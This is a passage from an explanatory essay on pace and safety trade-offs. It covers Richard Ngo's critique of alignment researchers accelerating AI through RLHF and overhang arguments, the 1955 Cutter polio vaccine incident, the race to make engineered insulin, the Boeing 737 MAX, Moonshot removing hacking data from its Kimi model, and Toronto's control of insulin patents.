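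### Ngo's criticism and the case of human feedback

The most detailed criticism from inside the field is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, published in August 2026. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, which he says he joined in large part for prestige and closeness to power. He writes about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its supporters planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). Ngo argues that they advanced capabilities far more, and justified this with predictions about consequences that nobody could check.

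His first main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that score well. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a step towards scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Christiano and Irving had each proposed ways for AI systems to help human judges do this.

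Ngo writes that the more ambitious methods "never came", while RLHF helped to turn language models into products. In 2021 some safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, because they thought being able to look things up would make it more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's first assistant also came from projects that their developers described as alignment research.

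Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, had already answered similar criticisms. He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder problems until they have tried the simple solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious methods also train models on expensive human judgements, so they need the same machinery. He thought RLHF was not very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

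Experiments could partly settle how much RLHF matters commercially, but the available evidence is mixed. Ngo cites people's preference for OpenAI's small RLHF-trained model over a much larger version of GPT-3. He later accepted that this may overstate the benefit, because the small model had learned to please the same group of raters who judged it. Critics also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which apparently had no RLHF and insulted its users, though it differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defenders reply that two successive OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, differed only modestly, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use.

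The same discussion shows how hard it is to estimate the effect on the pace of AI. One critic thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, an increase of only 2% to 5% on the $200 billion to $500 billion that the critic estimated was invested in total in 2023. The reply estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money would have a larger effect than that, because more of it would go directly into AGI research. By contrast, a commenter on *What just happened?* defending the safety researchers thought that their whole community had sped AI up by at most two to four years. These figures measure different things, but such a wide range still suggests that nobody has a reliable method.

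### The overhang argument

Ngo's second example is "overhang", a build-up of unused resources that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose AI is dangerous but controllable between levels 50 and 100 on some scale. Its level is proportional to the computing hardware used, and the available hardware doubles every two years. Developers who use all the hardware as it arrives will spend two years between those levels and can study the problems. If they stop at level 50 for four years and then use everything at once, they will jump to level 200. Working faster now therefore brings the danger sooner but gives developers more time to deal with it.

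Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He also preferred that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers already spending heavily would have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

The argument works only if early progress does not increase the supply of hardware. If impressive products attract so much investment that hardware doubles every six months, the two years between levels 50 and 100 shrink to six months. Investment rose enormously after ChatGPT. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in real US output in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo also recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo says he then learned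 that Altman planned to raise huge sums to build chip factories, which would increase it.

Ngo adds that people found overhangs in whatever area they wanted to work on. They assumed that something other than the input they had decided to speed up would limit progress later. The supposed limit kept moving as other people found reasons to speed up the other inputs too.

Defenders can still reasonably reply that they care about the pace of change at each level of capability, which could be slower if AI reaches that level earlier, when the world has fewer chips. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced in 2030 if companies had waited. But anyone who used the argument in 2022 was also predicting how hardware investment would go, and that prediction, which could be checked within a few years, now looks wrong.

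### The reply from Anthropic, and what can be settled

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied under *What just happened?* that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own work. He agreed that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect". But he defended RLHF on scientific grounds, arguing that if a complicated oversight method seemed to work and nobody had tried the simple one, researchers could not tell whether the complicated part had helped.

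Marks thought that Ngo had counted the costs of alignment research and assumed that the benefits were close to zero. He wrote that AI systems could already do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain from it, and that many write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. In his view, nearly any progress in alignment will make AI more useful and therefore more profitable, so showing that alignment research sped up development doesn't prove that it did more harm than good. Ngo answered that much of what had gone well was luck.

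Marks thought it "very unlikely" that speeding up a favoured developer was the best thing someone could do to improve the world. He also thought that joining a laboratory to gain political influence there was currently a weak plan. This is a notable concession from a senior researcher at Anthropic, although he was speaking for himself.

Researchers who said they were working on safety helped to build the methods behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and neither side denies this. But no evidence can settle whether AI would have arrived much later without them, or whether a later arrival would have been safer. Ngo accepts this, and says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His main charge, which does not depend on either question, is that the researchers reasoned in a way that would have let them justify almost anything.

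That is a claim about motives, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Ngo relies partly on his own memories. After readers reported that OpenAI had kept the scaling laws paper unpublished for about six months, he withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold it back. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the companies' fiercest critics, had praised a follow-up to the early research on human feedback, and said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time. A commenter on the first essay in the *What just happened?* series explains the whole pattern more simply, suggesting that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, well-meaning people could have produced these results without deceiving themselves.

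The argument continued after the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board. In response to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a critic who had also been affiliated with OpenAI said such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, "to behave in low-integrity ways".

### Pragmatism in the service of a mission

The "pragmatic alignment" that Ngo criticises does not fit a simple contrast between ideologues and pragmatists. The researchers had a strong mission and were flexible about how to pursue it, which is roughly the approach that the water-filter company's case supports. But pragmatism includes changing course when results are bad. The company could test its filters every month, while a researcher who judges results against an imagined alternative future never has to change course. Flexibility about means can then protect a belief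 from evidence almost as well as Lysenko's doctrine did, even when nobody forbids criticism.

Szilard's argument had an advantage over the AI companies' version because it concerned a particular rival. The capture of the Strasbourg papers and then Germany's surrender showed that the original reason for building the bomb had gone. Most scientists carried on anyway, but Rotblat and the petitioners could point to the change. The argument that someone less careful will build it has no such end point, because there is always another possible competitor. Ngo therefore wants researchers to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say publicly when one of those beliefs turns out to be false. His example is Anthropic's move to the frontier of AI capabilities. He thinks its employees could have responded better if Amodei had publicly explained an earlier intention not to advance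 capabilities, and he notes that none of them has publicly resigned over the change.

Another answer is to follow simple rules, such as not building what one fears. A commenter on *What just happened?* says that the field would have done better with the ethics of a five-year-old: tell the truth, and don't speed up AI or found companies that do. Others reply that people can also rationalise their choice of rules, and that sincere people disagree about what integrity requires. Another commenter counters that rules become hard to change once a community has formed around them, which makes them harder to twist for convenience. Someone who reasons from consequences, the commenter argues, can pass off a convenient change of mind as a response to new evidence.

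Restraint also has drawbacks for those who practise it. Jan Kulveit, who works with a Prague research group on the alignment of complex systems, recalls that in early 2023 its members saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps. They did not publish these ideas and worked on theory instead. Nobody gave them credit, and for the next two years the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

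## Safety under deadlines: polio vaccine, engineered insulin and the Boeing 737 MAX

Kulveit's group lost staff and money through its restraint. An organisation with a deadline may lose even more by stopping to check its work, whether the deadline comes from a cause or from a competitor. A charity's campaign against polio and Boeing's contest with Airbus both led to deaths that slower, more open checking could have prevented. The race to make human insulin in bacteria harmed nobody, although many scientists had feared that this kind of research could cause an epidemic.

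### The charity that paid for the polio vaccine

Polio, a viral disease that can paralyse or kill, struck almost 60,000 Americans in 1952 (Prabhu, 2021, *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*). The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938, led the campaign against it and raised money through millions of small donations. Its publicity also made people more afraid of the disease. An essay in The New Atlantis cites a poll from the early 1950s in which Americans feared only nuclear war more than polio.

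A polio vaccine became practical after John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins grew all three strains of the virus in laboratory cultures, which AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026) dates to 1949. The foundation then paid Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, to develop a vaccine from virus killed with formaldehyde. Several virologists who advised the foundation wanted more research first. The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, set up a smaller committee, which approved a trial.

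The foundation also paid for the trial, which had 1.8 million participants (Kurlander and Juhl, 2020). In the most rigorous part, about 200,000 children received the vaccine and about as many received a placebo, and neither families nor doctors knew which. Polio paralysed 16 per 100,000 of the vaccinated children and 57 per 100,000 of those given the placebo. Before anyone knew this result, O'Connor had committed about $9 million of the foundation's money to buy 27 million doses, so that factories would have vaccine ready for the summer 1955 polio season.

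### Why Cutter's vaccine contained live virus

Salk thought that formaldehyde destroyed the virus at a constant rate. If T is the time it takes to destroy nine-tenths of the virus, the amount left after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 10^(−t/T)

No test could detect the tiny amounts of live virus left near the end, so manufacturers measured the early decline and extrapolated from it. Suppose a dose starts with 10 million live particles and the number falls tenfold every half day. One particle would remain after three and a half days, and after nine days only one dose in 100 billion would contain a live particle.

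The Swedish virologist Sven Gard found that the decline slowed. One reason is that virus particles can stick together or lodge in debris, where formaldehyde reaches them slowly. If this protects one particle in 100,000, and T for these particles is three days, the dose starts with 100 protected particles. After nine days an average of 0.1 remain, so roughly one dose in ten is dangerous. Salk did not adopt Gard's proposed changes, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

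Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California, made the problem worse. Its glass filters removed less debris than Salk's filters, and it stored some filtered virus long enough for new clumps to form before treatment. It also took too few measurements to show when the decline was slowing. One of the three strains in the vaccine, Mahoney, was especially likely to cause paralysis if it survived.

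Cutter's final safety tests used samples too small to detect rare contamination. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus and a laboratory tests 60 doses, it will miss the contamination 94% of the time, although a batch of 100,000 doses would contain about 100 dangerous ones. Cutter found live virus in several batches and threw them away, but the batches that passed came from the same unreliable process.

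The trial had used stricter rules. Manufacturers had to produce several good batches in a row, and the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested every batch. The 1955 licensing rules required neither precaution, and companies did not have to report the batches they had discarded. Cutter had not supplied vaccine for the trial, so the trial's success was little evidence that Cutter's factory could make the vaccine safely.

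### The licence, the outbreak and the division of blame

On 12 April 1955 the trial's director, Thomas Francis, announced that the vaccine worked. Government advisers met for about two and a half hours that afternoon, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. The advisers did not know that Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had injected monkeys with samples of Cutter's vaccine months earlier and seen some become paralysed. Eddy had told her superiors, but according to Paul Offit's history of the episode, nobody passed the result on.

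Reports of polio among vaccinated children were circulating by 25 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine two days later. DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, estimates that the live virus infected 200,000 people, paralysed about 164 and killed ten. By Offit's count, 113 of the paralysed and five of the dead had not been vaccinated but caught the virus from people who had. In *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, one of the federal investigators recalls that they traced the outbreak to two batches.

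Cutter's mistakes were not the only cause. *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) linked further cases to a larger manufacturer, Wyeth, but the government marked the report "not for publication". The vaccine's makers had not fully understood the inactivation procedure, according to *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still made it pay damages, because a vaccine carries an implied promise of safety.

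Cutter was responsible for making contaminated batches and for treating repeated failures as isolated. The government was more responsible for letting those batches reach children, since it alone could refuse a licence and its own scientist had found the danger. The charity could not license vaccines, and it had paid for a rigorous trial. But its publicity and its stock of finished vaccine made any delay look indefensible, and O'Connor had bypassed the experts most likely to ask for a delay.

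In May the government suspended the whole programme while it inspected the factories. New rules required a second filtration during the formaldehyde treatment, larger test samples, more sensitive tests on monkeys and proof that a factory could consistently produce good batches. The small government laboratory that regulated vaccines became a separate division with more staff. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, and the killed-virus vaccine never caused another such outbreak.

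### Genentech, Harvard and the rules after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some feared accidentally creating a bacterium that spread cancer or another disease. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk.

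The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory using good safety practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those built for biological weapons research. NIH could withdraw money from scientists who broke the guidelines, but it had no similar power over private companies. Congress considered bills to cover industry in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, a fight that NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, describes in a memoir. Many companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily.

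Insulin was the obvious first product. People with diabetes relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, and Eli Lilly, which had sold it since the 1920s, worried about a shortage. Three groups tried to make human insulin in bacteria: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976 by the investor Robert Swanson and the UCSF biochemist Herbert Boyer.

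Gilbert's group worked from natural genes, starting with rat insulin and planning to copy the human gene from tumour tissue later. In July 1976 the city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, suspended experiments at the two highest containment levels for seven months. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, who was working on the rat gene, moved to a laboratory in New York State and worked there for most of a year with little success. The group needed a P4 laboratory to work on the human gene, and in September 1978 it borrowed one at Porton Down, a British military site. After weeks of work in protective clothing, the scientists found that rat DNA had contaminated their samples and that they had cloned the rat gene again.

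Genentech built its insulin genes from chemicals. Biologists already knew the order of insulin's 51 amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Three DNA letters specify each amino acid, so 153 letters were enough to encode the hormone. Chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles made the DNA in short pieces and joined them. Insulin consists of two chains, and bacteria tend to destroy such short foreign proteins, so the team attached the gene for each chain to the gene for a large bacterial protein. It then released the chains with a chemical that cuts proteins at the amino acid methionine, which left them intact because insulin contains no methionine. The team combined the two chains in August 1978 and announced its success on 6 September.

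The guidelines set containment mainly by where the DNA came from. This made scientific sense, because human tissue might carry unknown viruses along with the insulin gene. Genentech avoided much of the feared danger by using synthetic DNA, whose exact sequence its chemists knew. It could therefore work under much lighter precautions than Gilbert's group, and a university team that used synthetic DNA could have done the same. This difference probably affected the race more than the lack of legal control over companies did.

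The lack of coverage still caused problems. UCSF scientists cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then had to destroy the clones and start again. A company could have kept its clones without breaking any law. Rivals and journalists also could not be sure how careful the companies were. In November 1978, The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported concerns that a group under contract to Lilly might have taken shortcuts.

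Scott Stern's chapter on the race in *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) gives another reason Genentech won. The academic groups wanted to learn how natural genes work, and insulin was a convenient example, while Genentech had no income and needed a product to sell. Synthetic DNA would have taught Gilbert little about natural genes, so he might have chosen the slower method even under the same rules as Genentech.

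Lilly took over production and, although no law required it, asked NIH for permission to ferment more than the guidelines' limit of ten litres. NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, as experiments suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

The absence of a disaster by 1978 was weak evidence that the research was safe. If an experiment has been run n times without a disaster, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible chance of disaster at about 3/n per run. After 1,000 safe runs, the chance could still be 0.3% per run, which would be intolerable if the disaster were an epidemic. Decades of routine gene cloning have since produced much better evidence. Genentech's success also cannot show whether the precautions for human tissue were necessary, because the company did not use human tissue.

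### How the 737 MAX acquired a dangerous control system

In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead when American Airlines prepared to order from Airbus in 2011. The resulting 737 MAX was the 12th variant of a 1960s design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing told airlines that pilots of the previous model would not need simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did.

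The larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tail's horizontal surface to push the nose down. The first version acted only at high speed, when both the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft were unusually high. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The force trigger was not useful at low speeds, so MCAS now relied solely on one of the aircraft's two sensors of the wing's angle.

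Suppose each of two sensors independently fails on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor will receive a false reading once in 100,000 flights, while one that acts only when both indicate the same danger will act on false readings at most once in ten billion. But a system that compares two sensors must also warn pilots when the readings differ, and new warnings can require new training.

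The most detailed account of these decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the test. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could trigger the system. The next year Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how powerful the system had become.

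The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of its checking. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee's staff traced part of the problem to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Former employees said that financial results mattered more than engineering after the merger. *Built to Last* had contrasted the two companies and presented Boeing as the visionary one. The change of culture is plausible, but people who described it after the crashes were as open to the halo effect as those who had praised Boeing before the crashes.

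In October 2018 a wrongly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose up and MCAS pushed it down again until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators blamed MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the lack of information for pilots, but also poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people.

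Regulators grounded the fleet within days, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train in a simulator. Congress passed a law that year that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do checks on the agency's behalf.

Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, most of it compensation to airlines. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the FAA limited production of the aircraft. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement but later chose not to prosecute. A judge reluctantly dismissed the case in November 2025 (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

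Civil cases continued. In August 2026 Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, with the widow of a UN worker present (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A jury awarded $29 million to a UN engineer's family (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Also that month, a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the Alaska Airlines accident (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

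### Who could stop the work and who paid for delay

| Case | Who could stop it | Who saw the warning | Who would have paid for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | Government licensing officials, and Cutter for its own batches | Eddy and her superiors, and Cutter's staff | Unvaccinated children, the charity and the manufacturers |
| Engineered insulin | NIH for work it funded, local governments, and companies for their own work | Anyone who followed the public debate | Academic groups, and Genentech if its money ran out |
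| 737 MAX | Boeing's managers and the FAA | Boeing's engineers and test pilots, and the FAA after the first crash | Boeing and its customers |

In both disasters, someone inside the responsible institutions had noticed the danger, but the warning did not reach or did not persuade the people with authority. The geneticists published their fears before they had evidence of harm. Publishing caused the delays that Gilbert's group resented, but it also prevented any manager or official from suppressing the warning.

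The charity had a much better reason to hurry than Boeing did. In the 1954 trial, the vaccine prevented about 41 cases of paralysis per 100,000 children in one season. Withholding it from five million children for the whole next season might have led to about 2,000 cases, 12 times as many as Cutter's vaccine caused. But polio was most common in late summer, and the government could have shown its advisers Eddy's results in an afternoon. Repeating the trial's safety tests in April and May might have led to some deaths, but probably far fewer than withholding the vaccine all season.

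Boeing's haste was a mistake even commercially. For 200 aircraft, the discount promised to Southwest would have cost $200 million. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion by most estimates, a hundred times as much. Accepting the cost of the discount would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the chance of such a crisis by just over one percentage point. Other airlines might have wanted discounts too, and delay would have cost sales, but the required reduction in risk would still have been modest. The people working to the deadline had to meet cost and schedule targets, and none of those targets accounted for the risk of a rare disaster.

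Neither a charitable mission nor a profit motive reliably made people stop for safety concerns. People at the polio charity found every month without a vaccine unacceptable because of their sense of purpose, and Boeing's managers felt similarly about losing orders to Airbus.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

AI developers seldom publish how much a safety measure reduces their models' performance. Moonshot, the Chinese start-up that makes the open-weight Kimi models, did so in October 2026 when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's ability to break into software had risen steadily during the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

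Moonshot then tested models trained with and without the removal. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore moved Moonshot from first to second among these open models on this test, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

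Moonshot probably sacrificed little commercially. On a general test of coding agents, the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to top the open-weight rankings. Moonshot may also have wanted to stay ahead of regulation. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The new model was probably almost finished by then, but the company could have anticipated such rules.

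Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard depends on what closed models can already do, so it allows more dangerous releases as competitors advance. Developers of closed models can monitor users and block some requests, but anyone who downloads Kimi can remove its safeguards. A model can therefore meet Moonshot's standard and still give attackers abilities they could not previously use freely.

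An independent test in December supports both parts of this assessment. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to do so, but it was still behind the best closed models, as Moonshot had said. Cutter could recall unused vaccine and regulators could ground the 737 MAX, but Moonshot could pause only before it published the weights on 4 November, a month before the institute published its results.

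## Ownership that keeps a purpose in place: insulin patents and foundation-owned companies

Once Moonshot had published its model's weights, it could no longer control what people did with them. The University of Toronto faced a similar problem in 1922, when its researchers found a treatment for diabetes that others might make badly or try to monopolise. The university patented insulin and used the patents to decide who could make it. This worked well for about 20 years, but patents expire. Some founders who wanted more lasting protection for their company's purpose have given their shares to a foundation that must keep control of the company.

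### How Toronto controlled insulin

In January 1922 Leonard Thompson, a diabetic boy close to death, recovered after doctors in Toronto injected him with an extract of cattle pancreas. The surgeon Frederick Banting and the student Charles Best had developed the extract in John Macleod's department, and the biochemist James Collip had purified it. The university's nonprofit Connaught Laboratories then tried to make larger amounts, but Collip could not get the process to work at that scale between March and May, according to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*. George Clowes of the Indianapolis drug company Eli Lilly had offered to help the previous December, but Macleod had turned him down. In May the university asked Lilly to collaborate.

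Medical ethics at the time forbade doctors to restrict the supply of a treatment or profit from it, and Banting did not want his name on a patent. But if nobody at Toronto patented insulin, an outsider might patent something similar and restrict its production. Best and Collip therefore applied for a patent, and Banting joined them later because leaving out a main inventor could have invalidated an American patent. The inventors gave their rights to the university for a dollar each. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) shows that Toronto copied much of its plan from the University of Minnesota, which owned the patent on the hormone thyroxin and closely supervised the one company that made it. Toronto added a time limit to prevent any company from having a lasting monopoly.

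Lilly received the exclusive right to make and sell insulin in the United States, Mexico and South America for one year from 30 May 1922. In return, it had to share its improvements, supply insulin free for clinical trials and then sell it at cost for the rest of the experimental period. *Insulin at 100* (Badertscher and Rutty, 2020) reports that Lilly set aside $250,000 for the work, 6% of its capital.

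Lilly soon had trouble with batches losing their strength, which its chemist George Walden traced to acidity. A protein is least soluble at the acidity where its positive and negative charges balance, and at that point insulin was settling out and leaving the liquid weak. Walden realised that the sediment was the better product. It was 10 to 100 times as pure as any earlier insulin, and by the end of 1922 Lilly and Connaught could supply diabetes specialists across the United States and Canada.

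This success nearly ended the collaboration. The contract entitled Toronto to Lilly's patents on improvements outside the United States, but not to its US patents. Lilly applied for US patents on both Walden's process and the purer insulin, and the university's lawyer warned that this could give it an American monopoly. Toronto backed a rival claim by a St Louis researcher who had had a similar idea, and Lilly eventually transferred its patent to the university. Lilly kept its brand name, Iletin, and all licensed manufacturers agreed to share their future insulin patents through a pool. Cassier and Sinding credit Lilly with suggesting the pool, though Badertscher and Rutty say historians disagree. Lilly certainly had a commercial reason to want competitors to share their inventions, since it had been made to share its own.

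Lilly asked to keep its exclusive rights until January 1924 so it could recover its investment. The university's Insulin Committee refused and licensed other companies. It checked their factories and scientific staff, tested their batches in its own laboratory and approved their advertising. It could also challenge their prices, with auditors to settle any dispute. It could tell when a price was excessive because Connaught made insulin and knew what it cost. No government agency in North America had comparable powers over drugs. By the 1930s Lilly's insulin sold for 3.5% of its original price (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022, *The insulin market reaches 100*).

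Toronto's principles determined who would own the patents and when Lilly's monopoly would end. Toronto was pragmatic in letting an experienced manufacturer solve the production problem, and diabetics would probably have waited longer for insulin without Lilly's money and engineers. Agreeing on the time limit at the start was especially important because a year later Lilly knew more than anyone about making insulin and could fairly say that it had paid for most of the development. Lilly still did well because its early start gave it a lasting lead. But few universities could repeat the arrangement, since Toronto had an unusually broad patent and famous discoverers whom Lilly did not want to offend.

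Britain's Medical Research Council, which managed the patents in the United Kingdom, thought Toronto had compromised too much. Toronto charged manufacturers a royalty of 5% of sales to fund medical research, and the council objected that patients would end up paying it. Toronto replied that it tested North American insulin free of charge, while British companies had to pay for their tests. The royalties had brought in C$8 million by 1956. Even under Toronto's supervision, Lilly and two other manufacturers faced accusations of price fixing by 1941, according to the campaign group Patients for Affordable Drugs' *The Truth About Insulin Prices* (2019).

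### Insulin prices after the patents expired

Toronto's basic patents expired around 1941. In 1941 Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to test every batch of insulin, and in 1942 Lilly began sending its samples only to the government. The government had taken over the committee's work on quality, but no American agency took over the committee's power to challenge prices.

Manufacturers kept improving insulin and patenting the improvements. Greene's *Testimony for the Record* (2018) lists longer-acting versions from the 1930s to the 1950s, purer ones in the 1970s, engineered human insulin in the 1980s, and then analogues, which are altered molecules that act faster or last longer than human insulin. In 2015 every insulin on sale in the United States came from Lilly, Novo Nordisk or Sanofi. The price of a vial of Lilly's analogue Humalog rose from $21 in 1999 to $322 in 2019.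 Someone who injects 40 units a day needs about 15 vials a year, which would have cost about $4,700 at the 2019 price. Beran and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could sell a year's supply of most analogues for less than $133 and still make a 30% profit. In one survey Greene cites, more than a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes had rationed their insulin in the previous year because of its cost.

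The loss of Toronto's control cannot fully explain the high price of insulin in America, because its patents expired everywhere and Americans pay five to ten times as much as people in other countries. Much of the money goes to middlemen. Pharmacy benefit managers, which decide which drugs American insurers will cover, negotiate rebates from manufacturers. Suppose one insulin has a list price of $300 and a $200 rebate, and an identical one costs $100 with no rebate. Both have a net price of $100, but a manager that keeps part of the rebate will prefer the first, and a patient whose insurance has not started paying will be charged $300. The Federal Trade Commission sued the largest managers over this practice. CVS Caremark settled in July 2026 on terms much like those Express Scripts had accepted, and must stop preferring higher-cost versions of drugs on its standard lists (Pifer Parduhn,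 2026, *CVS Caremark reaches settlement with FTC over insulin suit*).

In Canada, Connaught gave the public some protection after the patents expired. *Couldn't live without it* (Rutty, 2008) reports that Connaught remained the only Canadian insulin manufacturer and aimed for the lowest possible price until production left Canadian control in 1984. Owning a factory therefore preserved the original purpose for about 40 years longer than owning the patents did.

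American governments have recently focused on what patients pay. Since 2023, federal law has capped insulin costs at $35 a month for people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. KFF's *Out-of-Pocket Costs for Insulin Among People with Medicare Decreased by Half* (2026) reports that Medicare patients without low-income subsidies paid $25 per prescription in 2024, down from $54 in 2020. State caps in 2026 covered about 0.99 million privately insured adults who use insulin but left out about 2.9 million, according to ReachMD's *State Insulin Caps Left Most Insured Adults Uncovered* (2026). A Senate committee approved a wider cap that July (Etzel, *Hospital transparency and insulin price cap bills advance to Senate floor*, 2026). California now sells insulin under its own label, but Hart found in *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* (2026) that it was slow to reach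 pharmacies.

A cap on what patients pay leaves insurers, and the people who pay premiums, to cover the rest. Toronto's committee could instead compare the manufacturer's price with its costs. Competition and large cuts to list prices have also helped some American patients and, unlike a cap, they reduce what manufacturers charge.

The other two manufacturers had closely followed Lilly's price increases. A charitable foundation controls one of them, Novo Nordisk, so foundation ownership did not keep a life-saving drug cheap.

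### How foundation ownership works

In a foundation-owned company, a charitable or purpose foundation holds enough votes to control the business, and nobody can buy it out. The founder usually donates the shares and writes a charter that sets out the foundation's purpose. The foundation's board votes at the company's shareholder meetings and can elect most of the company's directors. A foundation has no owners, so its share of the profits goes back into the business or to the causes in its charter.

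| Foundation | Who chooses its leaders | What it must keep | Where its income goes |
|---|---|---|---|
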